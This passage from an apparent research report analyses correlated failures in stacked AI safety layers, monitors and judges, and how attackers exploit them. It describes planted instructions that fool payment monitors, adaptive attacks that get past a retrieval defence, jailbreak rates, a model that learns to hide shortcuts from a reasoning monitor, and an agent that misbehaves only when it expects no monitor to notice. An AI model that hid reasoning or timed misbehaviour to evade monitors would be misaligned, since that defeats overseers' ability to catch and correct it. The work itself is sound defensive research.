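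Yang found no sign that disguising a command, such as by encoding it, causes shared misses. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised action than an undisguised one. This is only weak evidence against disguise as the main explanation, because no pair of judges jointly missed more than three disguised actions.

Other research also suggests that AI systems find the same situations hard. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of how AI agents choose their next action, in which the errors of 14 competent systems were concentrated in the same 141 situations. Because these systems were making decisions rather than checking for harm, the study supports the idea that different systems struggle with the same cases but doesn't show how large the effect is for safety layers.

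Some cases are hard because the text a layer reads doesn't contain the evidence. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied monitors that check whether an AI assistant has revealed one customer's data to another. Suppose a customer asks for the delivery address on file and receives someone else's. A monitor that sees only the conversation can only guess whether the address is the right one, and adding more monitors that read the same conversation doesn't help.

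Xu also tested leaks that are visible in the conversation, such as an assistant that gives a blood type as the delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was the right kind got every case right. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In a further test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, which shows that they could often do the check but didn't do it unless told to.

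Better instructions or a small fixed program can catch the visible leaks that the language models miss. To catch invisible leaks, a monitor needs more information. Xu got 90% accuracy by rerunning the same request with the other customers' data changed and telling the models to compare the answers. Xu explains why monitors might miss the same leaks but doesn't report how often the nine models did.

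In a small example of a shared miss, two leading language models reviewed an early version of Xu's test and approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have guessed the answer without understanding the leak. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's main findings.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

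The evidence suggests that buying a judge model from a different company only slightly reduces the blind spots it shares with the model it judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
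|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that corrects for accuracy and also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

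These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They aren't joint miss rates, which measure how often both are wrong. A layer that can only block or pass is wrong about a harmful case only when it passes it. Any two such layers would therefore agree on 100% of the harmful cases they both get wrong, even if their errors were independent.

Another test by Kim and colleagues is more relevant to developers of safety layers. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so when one model rated a candidate too highly, the other usually did as well.

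Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly will seem to make the same mistake. Safety tests have the same problem. If a harmless request is mislabeled as harmful, good layers will pass it and the evaluator will record a joint miss. This matters most for very good layers, because a few wrong labels could account for most of their apparent joint misses. Yang's third collection reduces the problem by including only actions on which an independent annotator agreed with the original label. The annotator disagreed on 31 of 224.

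Yang's fifth judge provides the most direct evidence on safety layers from different companies. On the two collections it judged, DeepSeek's model paired with GPT-5.5 was worth about 1.26 equivalent layers. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 in the main study, so using judges from two companies had no clear benefit. DeepSeek's model paired with the rules was worth about 1.83.

This doesn't prove that all language models miss the same cases. Yang gave the judges very similar instructions, which could have made their errors more alike. Every judge was also a general-purpose chat model, so the results don't show how a classifier trained for a specific danger would compare. Still, developers have better evidence for pairing a language-model judge with a layer that works in a different way than for pairing it with another company's model.

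### When one layer changes what another can see

Besides failing on the same cases, layers can interact. One layer can change how often another errs, as the computer aid did with the mammogram readers.

Software layers can also interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer that alters a prompt, or adds text to it, changes what the next layer receives. Suppose one layer shortens long prompts before a classifier reads them. If it removes the only sign of danger, the classifier will miss a request it would have caught alone. If it removes only distracting text, the classifier may do better. Either way, the evaluator has to test the classifier on the shortened prompts, because its results on the original prompts don't measure its performance in the stack.

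Training can affect a monitor in the same way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating on a task. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

In an invented example, a model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks, and 90 of them are mentioned in its reasoning. A monitor catches all the mentioned shortcuts and no others, so it misses 10%. After training with the penalty, the model takes 60 shortcuts on the same tasks, and 36 of them are mentioned. The monitor is unchanged but now misses 24 of the 60, or 40%.

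Part of that rise comes from the fall in mentioned shortcuts. If the number of unmentioned shortcuts had stayed at 10, the monitor would have missed 10 of 46 shortcuts, or about 22%. The rest comes from the 14 additional shortcuts that the model takes without mentioning. This risk is a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The training and the monitor are both meant to protect against shortcuts, but in this example the training makes the monitor less effective. Correlation figures from before the training would not have predicted this. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the monitor reported would see a fall from 90 to 36 and might conclude that the training had worked. To detect the problem, the developer needs to measure the monitor again after training and find shortcuts in a way that doesn't rely on the written reasoning, such as checking the finished work.

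## Can one stack be made to correlate differently on harmful and on harmless cases?

It can, if the two kinds of error have different causes and the designer can change one cause without affecting the other. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found such a case among AI monitors that check payments. Monitors that missed the same frauds had read the same falsified record. Monitors that wrongly blocked the same correct payments mostly used models that obey instructions hidden in the text they read, regardless of which record they were given.

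### The two patterns a designer wants

A designer wants the layers of an OR stack to miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones, and wants the reverse from a cascade. Both patterns are logically possible because the two correlations are measured on different cases, so the overlap in errors on harmful requests does not limit the overlap on harmless ones.

In the invented test of layers A and B, each layer missed 100 of 1,000 harmful cases and flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. The table shows the two extremes with those individual rates unchanged.

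| | OR: misses | OR: false alarms | AND: misses | AND: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate misses, shared false alarms | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Shared misses, separate false alarms | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, adding B to A under the OR rule removes every miss and adds no false alarms. In the second, it removes no misses and doubles the false alarms. An evaluator who tested each layer alone would get the same results in both rows.

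A developer could aim for either pattern by training or tuning B on the cases that A leaves to it. These are the cases A passes under the OR rule, or the cases A flags in a cascade. If B catches the harmful cases A missed and passes the harmless cases A passed, the stack has the first row's pattern without the developer having to aim at a correlation directly. But B then suits one version of A, so the developer would have to retest the pair whenever A changed.

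### Why "use different models" changes both correlations

The usual advice for reducing correlation is to build layers from different models. A model's training affects how it judges both a poisoner's request and a toxicology student's homework, so if a second model misses different requests from the first, we should expect it to raise false alarms on different requests too. An OR stack then misses fewer harmful requests but flags more harmless ones. In Yang's study, for example, the fixed rules shared few misses with the language-model judges, and almost no false alarms with most of them.

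The two correlations sometimes differ. In the sheep study by Mathevon and colleagues, the DNA test's misses were not clearly correlated with those of the blood tests, but the DNA and blood tests wrongly flagged the same healthy sheep more often than chance. One possible reason is that related bacteria in the environment can affect healthy animals' results. This is the pattern an OR stack needs. The two blood tests were correlated with each other on both kinds of error.

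The sheep example also shows that the right pattern may help only a little. The DNA test flagged only about 1% of healthy sheep, and a blood test flagged 5.2%. Together they would flag about 6.1% of healthy sheep if their errors were independent and 5.2% if their errors overlapped fully.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers fail differently. The first, separation, keeps the layers away from common causes of failure, for example by having separate teams build them. At best, a designer can expect this to make the layers' failures independent. OpenAI's separate training of refusals and classifiers is an example of separation.

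With forced diversity, designers accept that some influences will reach every layer and try to make the layers respond to them differently, for example by requiring each team to use a different algorithm. The correlation can then fall below zero, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, but the designers don't know in advance which cases the change will affect.

Tailored diversity requires the designer to know where each layer is weak. Each layer should be "especially strong against those threats most likely to penetrate the other layers". Littlewood and Strigini thought this was more realistic for detecting attacks than for software in general, because a designer can work out from the cues a detector uses what it will probably miss.

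Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with missed attacks. If we apply their scheme to false alarms as well, only tailored diversity can deliberately target one kind of error. Separation and forced diversity change whatever the common influence affected, which will often be both kinds. Even a tailored layer built to catch dangerous requests in a rare language may also flag many innocent ones in that language, so its designer needs to test it on both.

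### Voting as a range between OR and AND

A k-out-of-n rule blocks a case if at least k of the n layers flag it. With k = 1 it is the OR rule, and with k = n it is the AND rule. Raising k lowers false alarms and raises misses.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a 2-out-of-3 stack misses a harmful case when exactly two layers miss it or all three do:

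3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. Both rates are lower than those of any single layer, which neither OR nor AND can achieve.

Now suppose that layers A and B always err together, while C still errs independently. A and B then always vote the same way and outvote C whenever it disagrees, so the stack has exactly A's error rates.

| | Misses, all independent | Misses, A and B err together | False alarms, all independent | False alarms, A and B err together |
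|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-3 (OR) | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% | 9.75% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 3-out-of-3 (AND) | 27.1% | 19% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Overlap reduces one kind of error under OR and AND, but it increases both kinds under the 2-out-of-3 rule, because each then requires two layers to fail on the same case. The designer of a majority vote should therefore look for layers that miss different harmful cases and flag different harmless ones. If A and B shared only their misses, the stack would miss 10% of harmful cases but still block only 0.7% of harmless ones.

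A majority can even do worse than a single layer. For three layers,

P(at least two err) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

where P₁₂ is the share of cases on which layers 1 and 2 both err, and P₁₂₃ the share on which all three do. If each layer misses 10% and each pair has a phi of 0.5, each pair misses 5.5% together. The vote then misses between 5.5% and 14.5%, depending on how often all three fail. At the upper end, nearly every miss involves exactly two layers, which outvote the one that was right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a related problem among language models that grade answers. The best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote, because weaker judges with correlated errors diluted its verdict.

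The best k therefore depends on the correlation. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) makes this point about radio receivers that vote on whether someone is using a frequency. As the receivers move, the correlation between their verdicts changes, so the required number of votes must change too.

If a designer knows that A and B fail together, an alternative is to count them as one layer.

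### Twelve monitors and three records

Zanolini tested a version of this idea on an AI agent that pays suppliers. Before a payment went through, each monitor compared it with one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. Zanolini used the same four small language models for each record, which made twelve monitors. Every monitor also read a note from the agent justifying the payment.

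Here a miss is a fraud that a monitor approves, and a false alarm is a correct payment that it blocks. The attacks either falsified a record or planted misleading text in a record or in the agent's note. After a pilot, Zanolini set the predictions before testing them on 6,560 new cases.

Whether a monitor missed a fraud depended on which record it had read. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, either no monitor approved the fraud or all those that did had read the same record. Text in the agent's note, which every monitor read, never reliably got a fraud approved.

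Monitors raised more false alarms when their underlying model was more prone to obey planted instructions. Zanolini aimed each of 38 texts containing such instructions at one or two models. All 38 made Ministral's monitors reject at least half of the correct payments, while 17 did this to Qwen's monitors, 9 to Llama's and none to Gemma's. Texts written for one model often worked on others, and they also worked on monitors that read different records.

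Records still had some influence on false alarms, because a falsified record also makes the monitors that read it block a correct payment. Contrary to Zanolini's prediction, two monitors that shared a record were more likely to wrongly block a payment together than two that shared a model. Giving monitors different records therefore affects false alarms as well as misses, and it means that one falsified record can trigger a false alarm under the OR rule.

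Two other changes reduced false alarms more selectively. When Zanolini hid the agent's note from the monitors, the instructions planted in it caused almost no false alarms on correct payments. Misses changed little because the note had hardly ever caused any. Using stronger models had a similar result. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored every planted instruction and Gemini 4 Argon ignored all but one, but a falsified record still misled all three when they were checking that record.

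Zanolini then compared rules for combining the twelve verdicts. The two-record rule lets a payment through only if monitors reading at least two different records approve it.

| Approvals needed for a payment to go through | Frauds let through | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 monitors (the OR rule for blocking) | 0% | 99.3% |
| At least 7 | 0% | 57.1% |
| At least 5 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
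| Enough in a weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Readers of at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Most of the payments used to calculate these figures were under attack, so the last column doesn't show how often the rules would block payments in normal use.

The simple counts did badly because one attack calls for a high threshold and the other for a low one. A falsified record can produce four wrong approvals, one from each model that reads it, so a count must require at least five approvals to be safe. But the most effective planted instructions left only two to four monitors approving a correct payment. A count of five blocks that payment, while the two-record rule lets it through as long as the monitors that still approve it read different records. The weighted vote did better than the simple counts by giving more weight to monitors that had been more accurate on earlier attacks.

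The advantage over the weighted vote was 6.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3.3 to 9.8. It was smaller when Zanolini chose the rules without seeing any attacks written for one of the models. In three of those four comparisons, it fell below the five points Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

It also depends on having a mixture of monitors. With Opus and Astra, every rule that required approvals from two of the three records, but not all three, made no errors in the test. When all three monitors ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which often obeys planted instructions, every rule blocked at least 34.5% of correct payments. Counting records helps when an attacker can manipulate some, but not all, of the monitors into blocking.

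A designer would not have found this rule by measuring the monitors' errors on ordinary payments. The correlation between two monitors' errors without an attack barely predicted whether an attack would fool both (a rank correlation of −0.11). Whether they read the same record predicted this much better (0.70).

### When no rule can be both safe and usable

Suppose three monitors check payments. Two are language models, one reading the invoice and one the portal. The third is a rule engine, a fixed program that compares the payment's details with the company's record. On Monday the payment is correct, but a planted instruction makes both models block it, so only the rule engine approves. On Tuesday the payment is a fraud and someone has falsified the company's record, so again only the rule engine approves. Because the verdicts are the same on both days, any rule for combining them will either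 approve both payments or block both.

Zanolini states the general condition. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any set that one attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A rule that makes neither error under any of these attacks exists only if

**A ∪ R ≠ M, for every such A and R**

The condition is that no pair of attacks, one of each kind, can fool every monitor between them, even if the attacks happen on different payments. In the example, A is the rule engine and R is the two models. Together they include all three monitors, so the condition fails. If a second rule engine replaces the model that reads the portal, the condition holds. A planted instruction then leaves two monitors approving a correct payment, while a falsified record leaves only one approving a fraud, so requiring two approvals lets the correct payment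 through and blocks the fraud.

The pilot shows why the two kinds of error need separate lists. Zanolini first put all the sets of fooled monitors into one list and found two sets that together covered all twelve monitors. By the standard theory, this meant no rule could work. But both sets consisted of monitors fooled into blocking, and two attacks that each cause a false alarm can't let a fraud through. With separate lists, the monitors met the condition.

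In the main study, no rule for the twelve monitors would have withstood every attack tested. One planted text made ten of them block correct payments. The two that still approved, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice, and a falsified invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting such an outcome as a negative result, and did. The two-record rule's 0.9% is an average over the attacks tested.

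Adding a rule engine as a thirteenth monitor restored the condition. The engine checks the company's own record, and persuasive text can't change its result, so approvals still came from readers of two records after the worst planted instruction. With the engine added, the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%.

One rule engine isn't always enough. If an attacker persuades every language model and also falsifies b records, a correct payment gets through only if there are at least 2b + 1 monitors that can't be persuaded, each with its own record, so one falsified record requires three rule engines. Zanolini concedes that in this task three rule engines would make the language models unnecessary. The models are useful for checks a fixed program can't do, such as reading an email or judging whether a payment is plausible.

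The payments and suppliers were fictional, and each of the three records contained everything needed to check a payment. Few AI safety layers have such records. A classifier that judges whether a biology question is dangerous has no second document to compare the question with. An input classifier and an output classifier read different text, but the user can influence both.

### Combining scores instead of verdicts

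Most classifiers produce a score and flag a case if the score is above a threshold, which discards how far the score is from the threshold. Suppose two layers under the OR rule both flag scores above 0.8. The stack blocks a request that scores 0.81 on one layer and 0.02 on the other, but passes one that scores 0.79 on both, even though the second may well be more dangerous.

The best test compares how likely the layers' outputs are on harmful and on harmless cases:

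**L(v) = P(v | harmful) / P(v | harmless)**

Here v is the full set of scores or verdicts on a case. The stack blocks the case if L(v) is above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same outputs has fewer misses at the same false-alarm rate. Both probabilities are joint, so the correlation on harmful cases affects the numerator and the correlation on harmless cases affects the denominator.

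This can be worked out for two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 5% of harmless ones. If exactly one layer flags a case, the ratio is

L = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.95) × (1 − phi on harmful cases) / (1 − phi on harmless cases)

| Phi on harmful cases | Phi on harmless cases | L if one layer flags | L if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 324 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 342 |
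| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 33 |

When the layers share false alarms, they disagree less often on harmless cases, so a flag from only one layer is stronger evidence of harm and flags from both are weaker evidence. When they share misses, they disagree less often on harmful cases, so a flag from only one layer is weaker evidence. If phi is the same on harmful and harmless cases, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a flag from only one layer.

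The threshold depends on how rare harmful cases are and how bad each error is. With 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the stack should block when L is above 2. That means blocking on a single flag (the OR rule) in the second row, and only when both layers flag (the AND rule) in the other three. The solo rates are the same in every row, so they aren't enough to determine which rule is better.

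With more layers, an unusual rule for combining their results may work best. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 ways of turning three COVID-19 test results into one diagnosis. One of the most efficient rules was to diagnose an infection if the third test was positive or the first two both were. They calculated that this rule would detect 84.6% of infections and wrongly flag about 0.003% of uninfected people. A majority vote was not among the efficient rules. They assumed that the tests' errors were independent, so the ranking could change for real tests.

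Engineers who combine sensor readings have worked on the same problem. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) notes that fixed OR, AND and majority rules don't minimise total error. The usual alternative is to weight each sensor by its accuracy, but *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that this is optimal only if the sensors err independently and their error rates are known. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) shows that for correlated sensors, the best rule also needs weights for combinations of verdicts, such as "A and B both flagged".

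*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applied this to language models used as judges. The method estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, separately for each true answer. In the paper's model, the best rule for combining the judges' answers is a weighted vote if those tendencies are the same for every true answer, but the rule needs an extra term for each pair if they differ.

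They illustrate the difference with an extreme example in which each judge flags half of all harmful cases and half of all harmless ones, so a single judge is useless. But the judges mostly agree on harmful cases, whether they flag or pass, and split roughly evenly on harmless ones. Weighting the judges by their individual accuracy is no better than guessing, but with enough judges, the degree of agreement identifies harmful cases almost perfectly.

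The gains on real data were smaller. Six judges (two Claude models, two Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1) each classified online comments as toxic or not. A majority vote was right on 69% of the comments and a weighted vote on 72%. Including pairwise tendencies between judges raised accuracy to 77% when these were assumed to be the same for toxic and non-toxic comments, and to 79% when they were allowed to differ. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how the improvement was divided between misses and false alarms.

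A designer can also choose the rule by the loss its errors cause. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) compares OR, AND and majority rules for security tools with a rule that raises an alarm whenever doing so minimises the total loss from both types of error. This last rule could reduce the loss considerably.

### The data a joint test needs

To estimate L, a developer has to run every layer on the same harmful and harmless cases. The logs of a cascade, such as Claude Code's auto mode, aren't enough. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates are generally biased when only cases with certain first results get the second test, unless the analysis corrects for it.

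The developer also needs separate estimates, for harmful and for harmless cases, of the 31 numbers that describe how five layers err together. Considering only pairs of layers takes fewer numbers but leaves out any tendency of three or more to fail together. Working with the layers' scores takes still more data or stronger assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

Rare patterns are the hardest to estimate, and they can matter a lot. If a pattern occurs in one harmless case in 10,000, a test on 20,000 harmless cases will contain about two examples of it. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their toxicity model with up to 3,000 comments, but they deliberately chose comments from all levels of toxicity. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will usually contain no harmful requests.

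Even a good estimate can go out of date. Suppose a developer finds a phi of 0 on harmful cases and 0.5 on harmless ones, so blocks on a single flag, as in the second row of the table. Then a new group of users arrives, and the layers start raising false alarms on different requests. The stack now blocks 9.75% of harmless requests instead of 7.4%, and a single flag no longer justifies blocking. Monitoring each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because neither layer's solo error rate has changed. Balasubramanian and colleagues criticize a rival method on similar grounds, because its pairwise statistics need a lot of data and can become unreliable when the mix of cases changes. Their own method also relies on pairwise estimates, so it could have the same weakness. An attacker who knows the rule could also change the mix on purpose.

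A developer who knows why layers fail together can work with less data. For example, Zanolini's two-record rule has no weights to estimate, and applying it requires only a list of which monitor reads which record.

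## Do measured correlations still hold against an attacker who adapts?

Measured correlations between misses often don't hold against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker can concentrate on the cases that every layer misses. Correlations between false alarms are usually more stable, since most harmless requests come from people who aren't trying to influence the layers.

When the online magazine Foom posted an article on the forum LessWrong about Dung and Mai's work on correlated failures, a reader objected that correlation "doesn't matter when you have an intelligent adversary". Such an adversary can cause failures that normally wouldn't coincide to happen together. The article's writer called this a valid criticism. The reader was thinking mainly of AI systems more powerful than today's, but the objection applies equally to a person looking for a jailbreak.

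### How an attacker can change the correlation

Suppose two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 10 of those misses are shared. Independent errors would produce the same overlap, so phi is 0 and an evaluator would see no reason to worry about correlation. An attacker then works out what the 10 shared misses have in common and sends more requests like them. If both layers miss these too, phi rises even though neither layer has changed.

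| Share of attempts that resemble the shared misses | Each layer misses | Product of the two rates | Both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary requests) | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | 3.3% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

In the covariance equation for two layers' joint miss rate, every average is weighted by how often each case arrives, and the attacker controls those weights. An attacker who knows enough can raise the joint miss rate to

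max over all cases x of θA(x) × θB(x)

which is 1 if even one kind of request always gets past both layers. The correlation on ordinary requests puts no limit on this maximum. A low phi can show that shared misses are rare, but not that they are hard to find.

### Does probability still apply to deliberate attacks?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that deliberate failures can be included in a probability model, just as software failures can. Nobody knows when the conditions that trigger a bug will next occur, so software failures are uncertain even though bugs are "systematic", meaning the same conditions always trigger them. Some engineers had concluded from this that software failures weren't random enough for probability. Attacks are uncertain in a similar way. Attackers know what they intend to do but not exactly how the system will respond, while defenders may know the system better but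 can't predict the next attack. Both have to reason with probabilities, even if these partly express judgement.

This shows that probability applies, but not that the probabilities measured before an attack will hold during it. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the rate of first discoveries does little to predict later intrusions. They also consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments.

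In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) point out that even a well-calibrated defender can have the wrong probabilities, because attackers act on what they themselves know. They were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that probabilities for terrorism are not fundamentally different from those for natural hazards or engineered systems.

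In one of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. A defender who reasons from these figures expects B and spends the whole budget on stopping it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't and that the attacker turns to A. With the losses Brown and Cox assume, protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget saves 576,000.

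The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* likewise concludes that event trees, which assign a probability to each step of a possible attack, are not enough on their own to model terrorism.

Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. For safety layers, this could mean assuming that the attacker will choose the worst type of request. In the earlier example with two languages, 2% of all harmful requests got past both layers A and B. If the attacker writes only in the rare language, 9% get past both. If layer C, which was built for that language, replaces B, the attacker does best in English. A misses 5% of harmful requests in English, so at most 5% get past both layers, whatever mix of languages the attacker chooses.

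So layers that cover each other's weaknesses still help against an attacker who can only choose the type of request. But the 5% limit no longer holds if the attacker can find the English requests that both layers miss.

An attacker can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe attackers who wait until their chance of success is above some threshold, and the more patient ones succeed more often when they act. An AI agent trying to evade its monitors might behave well on 99 tasks and misbehave on the one where it expects no monitor to notice. Monitors that catch most harmful actions in a random test could miss most of the harmful actions this agent takes.

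### What it costs to find a shared miss

Real attackers have to search for shared misses with limited time, money and knowledge of the layers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a group of redundant servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the effort needed to break into all of them grows roughly in proportion to their number, but if they share a software flaw, an attacker who has found it can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. A second layer's value against an attacker therefore depends on how much work it adds for someone who can already beat the first.

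Each failed attempt also risks detection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded independently, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of at least one success. But suppose the company permanently bans some attackers after failed attempts. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

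p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. With p at 1.4% and d at 10%, this is only 12%. With d at 1%, it is 59%. The true figure could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring safeguards by how long attackers need to get past them. A developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers should be more competent on average than the novices the developer is worried about. When a tester would have been banned, the evaluator lets them continue but adds the time it would take to get around the ban to their total.

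The developer then compares the total time with how long attackers are willing to spend. Suppose a project takes 20 days with an unprotected AI model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60. In Clymer and colleagues' risk model, an attacker has the same chance of success after 80 days as they would have had after 20 without the safeguards, so the safeguards work to the extent that attackers give up before 80 days.

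This protection can disappear quickly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on almost any request, because other attackers no longer have to find their own. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures and found that risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still had to carry out their projects. A developer who could respond within a month would therefore have been in time. They concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

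Some models have become harder to attack. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Cost deters some attackers more than others. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that people who attack internet users in bulk need to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally help an attacker get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. A spammer who uses a language model also needs to make a profit on average, but someone who wants to build one biological weapon doesn't.

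### What happens when attackers adapt

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-layer stack against fixed and adaptive attacks. The stack protects a system that looks up documents before answering a question. An attacker can mislead such a system by planting false documents. The first layer screens documents as they enter the collection, the second ranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third checks whether three models from different companies agree on the answer.

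| Question set and attack | Attack success without defences | With all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fixed attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive attack | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive attack | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker got all 500 test documents past the first layer. The other two layers gave no protection, because both relied on the same retrieved documents. The three models agreed up to 96% of the time while the attack succeeded almost every time, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that having models read documents separately would be better than using models from different companies.

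Adapting doesn't always help attackers this much. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for AI agents. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Some of that increase may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which were known to be vulnerable.

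In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), an attacker that coordinated across several layers did no better than one that attacked a single layer. The coordinated attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. Part of the system also enforces fixed limits on what the model can authorise, and the attacker's text cannot change them.

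### Three ways to measure layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed show that "failing together" can mean three different things once an attacker adapts. They attacked seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, trying to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level overlap | Attack each layer separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each layer |
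| Prompt-level overlap | Give every layer the same prompts | Whether the same input gets past both layers |
| Assembled-stack rate | Attack all the layers together | What gets through the whole stack |

Suppose an attacker has two prompts that produce the same harmful behaviour, and each gets past one of two layers but would be caught by the other. The layers' failures overlap completely if counted by behaviour, but not at all if counted by prompt. The joint error rate depends on the prompt-level overlap, because both layers have to judge the same input. Neither overlap determines whether a new attack on the full stack will succeed, especially if some layers change the text that later ones receive.

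Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked Vicuna with no safeguards in three separate runs. The runs succeeded on many of the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.62. Because this overlap occurred without any layers, a pair of layers would need a correlation above 0.62 to suggest a shared weakness.

No pair's correlation was clearly above the baseline. The 15 pairs without the guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was only 0.03 above the baseline, which varied by 0.09 between runs. Accounting for how easy it was to get each behaviour from the unprotected model cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of it. On Llama-2, difficulty explained only 34%, and the baseline was too unstable for a useful comparison.

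These layers were far from independent. The experiment just couldn't attribute their overlap to anything about the layers themselves.

The pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but such low values don't necessarily show diversity. The guard model missed only 3% of the attacks, while a filter that looks for unlikely text missed 72%. With miss rates that far apart, the correlation (phi) can't be much above 0.11, even if the filter misses everything the guard model misses. The measured correlation between these two layers was about 0.11, close to the highest value possible.

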